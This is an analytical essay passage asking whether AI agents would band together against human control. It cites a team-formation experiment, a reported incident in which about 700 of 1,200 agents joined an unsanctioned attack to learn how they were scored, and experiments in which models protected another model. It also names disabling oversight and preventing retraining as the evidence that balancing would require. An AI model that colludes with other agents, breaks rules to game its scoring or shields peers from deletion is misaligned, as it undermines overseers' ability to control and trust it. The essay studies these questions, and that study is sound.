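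The agents could form stable groups without judging their interests well. Guo and colleagues calculated a team's value from its members' skills, minus a penalty that grows quickly with team size. By that formula, a GPT-4 agent gets about 0.57 alone but only about 0.19 as its share of a pair with a Claude agent. All six agents would do better alone than in any team, although the mixed groups did answer more questions correctly with the detailed prompt than with the plain one. The experiment had no threat and no dominant player, so it shows that agents can settle into groups but not whom they would group against.

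The best evidence of large-scale joint action comes from an incident, not from a test designed to study alliances. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that had been communicating with one another joined an unsanctioned attack, apparently to learn how they were being scored. This makes it hard to argue that AI agents cannot cooperate in large numbers without permission.

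The agents seem to have attacked to get information about their scores, not to reduce human control, so the attack was not balancing against human dominance. An agent that breaks the rules to learn about its score may still be trying to succeed at a task that humans set. That 700 of the 1,200 agents joined therefore does not mean that 58 per cent of AIs would resist humans. The agents that stayed out may have done so because they had no use for the information, not because they were loyal to humans.

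Evidence of balancing would have to show agents combining to reduce human power over them, for example by disabling oversight or preventing retraining, because they saw that power as a threat. In the experiments in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, models acted to protect another model, which is closer to balancing than the attack is. But a model might protect another out of something like loyalty, or because it had learned that deleting things is harmful, without seeing humans as a common threat.
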